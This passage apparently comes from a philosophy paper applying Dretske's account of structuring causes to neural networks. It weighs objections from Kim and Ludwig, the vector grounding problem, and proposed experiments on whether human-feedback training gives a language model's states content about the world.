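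Experiments on data support this objection. In the model of the machine parts, u depends only on the pairs of c and t in the actual notes. Blue tags may reliably mark the output of a worn machine, or they may just have happened to coincide with faults in this batch. Training on the same notes with the same random choices produces the same model in either case, so the reliability of the connection affects the model only through what the notes contain.

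Dretske could reply, as with the argument from fixed weights, that a cause can work through an intermediate. If blue tags and faults went together because of a worn machine, replacing the machine would have changed the notes and, through them, the model. The reliable connection is then a more remote structuring cause. But if the tags and faults went together by luck, only Hofmann and Schulte's description fits.

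The objection associated with Jaegwon Kim concerns competition between explanations. His essay *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010, first published in 1991) treats Dretske's problem as part of the larger problem of how mental states can cause physical events at all. Ludwig cites Kim for the general difficulty. Even if reasons are structuring causes, neuroscience can offer a rival explanation of the structure by describing how learning changed the brain. For a network, the rival explanation is the complete list of weight updates.

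Ludwig answers that the two explanations need not compete if one depends on the other. A desk holds up a computer because the desk is solid and also because of electrical forces at its surface, and its solidity consists in those forces. The machine-parts example has the same structure. The average of ct is nothing over and above the individual notes, and many different sets of notes with the same average, 0.8, would lead to the same weight. An experiment can show that the weight changes only if the average changes. But someone who thinks that only the individual updates are causes can accept that result, so the experiment doesn't settle the metaphysical question.

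Ludwig's remaining objection is easier to test by experiment. A belief's effects depend on the person's other beliefs and desires, so the fact that learning recruited the belief to cause one movement can't explain why it later causes a different one. Dretske could reply that learning recruits a state for a role it plays in combination with other states. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could recruit a state for such a role, and sees no coherent alternative to reinforcement.

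Gradient descent seems to be such a process. Let a further state g be +1 when the question is whether a part is faulty and −1 when it is whether the part is fit to sell, and let y = ugc. Each step now adds η(t − y)gc to u. Training strengthens the role of c in combination with g, so c comes to favor "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Researchers could also test how far such a role extends by training a network on one kind of question and checking whether c controls its answers to another. The advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues shows the corresponding effect in behavior, since training a model to advise others changed how the model itself acted.

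But Ludwig also asks how a learning process that responds only to nearby stimuli could be sensitive to the distant conditions that a belief is about. This part of the objection still applies to a gradient step, because the step depends on t, which is the inspector's label rather than the fault itself.

### The world or other text

If the inspector marked blue-tagged parts as faulty out of habit, the model would learn exactly what it learns when those parts really are faulty. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so their states may not be about the world at all. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, including those about coconuts, without ever seeing a coconut. The octopus might represent coconuts, or it might represent only the word.

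Several philosophers think that training history can give a model's states content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, require two relations that Dretske also emphasized. A state must carry information about a condition, and learning or selection must give it a function, which makes it possible for the state to misrepresent. They argue that text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and a language model likewise depends on testimony.

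They are more doubtful that pre-training supplies the right function, since success in pre-training means only predicting the next token. Human feedback is a better candidate. If raters reward true answers, the model acquires the function of producing true answers, and a false answer is a failure by that standard.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reaches a similar conclusion using an example in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone knows. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to state the facts. Which task it has depends on its training. Pre-training would have reinforced a false continuation if it was probable, whereas feedback can select against a false answer because it is false.

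*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives a more optimistic view of pre-training. Tracking the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, so training could select for states that track the world. Representation also doesn't require a direct causal link. A barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure affects both. The paper leaves the answer open for the octopus itself.

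Critics use training history for the opposite purpose, to argue that a model's behavior can be explained without appealing to a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the *etiological strategy* and find it inconclusive. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that theories of content based solely on evolutionary history will struggle with language models. Dretske's theory avoids this difficulty because it relies on learning, though it still excludes an agent without a past.

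Experiments can show whether a state gained control because it tracked what texts assert or only which words occur together, as with the invented towns. But they can't show whether a state gained control in pre-training because it tracked the world or only the text, because two different worlds that produced the same text would produce the same model.

Human feedback allows a better test. One group of raters would check every answer about capitals against the facts, and another would reward the city that texts mention most often with the country. The two groups would agree about France but not about Australia, where Sydney is more prominent than Canberra. Researchers would train one model with each group. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes a test they could then apply to both models. They would shift a model's activations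 to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words, and see which shift improved its performance more. If matching the real relations helped more only in the model trained with the fact-checking raters, then the facts, through the raters, would have helped to give that model's internal states control.

A skeptic could still say that those states indicate only what raters approve of. Raters who shared a mistaken belief would indeed have trained the model to repeat it. But a similar doubt applies to the rat. Its internal state indicates a pattern of stimulation in the eye as well as the light, and producing that pattern without the light would have trained the rat in the same way. Anyone who thinks the rat's state is about the light needs a principle for choosing the more distant condition over the stimulation in the eye, and must then ask whether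 that principle also applies to the model.
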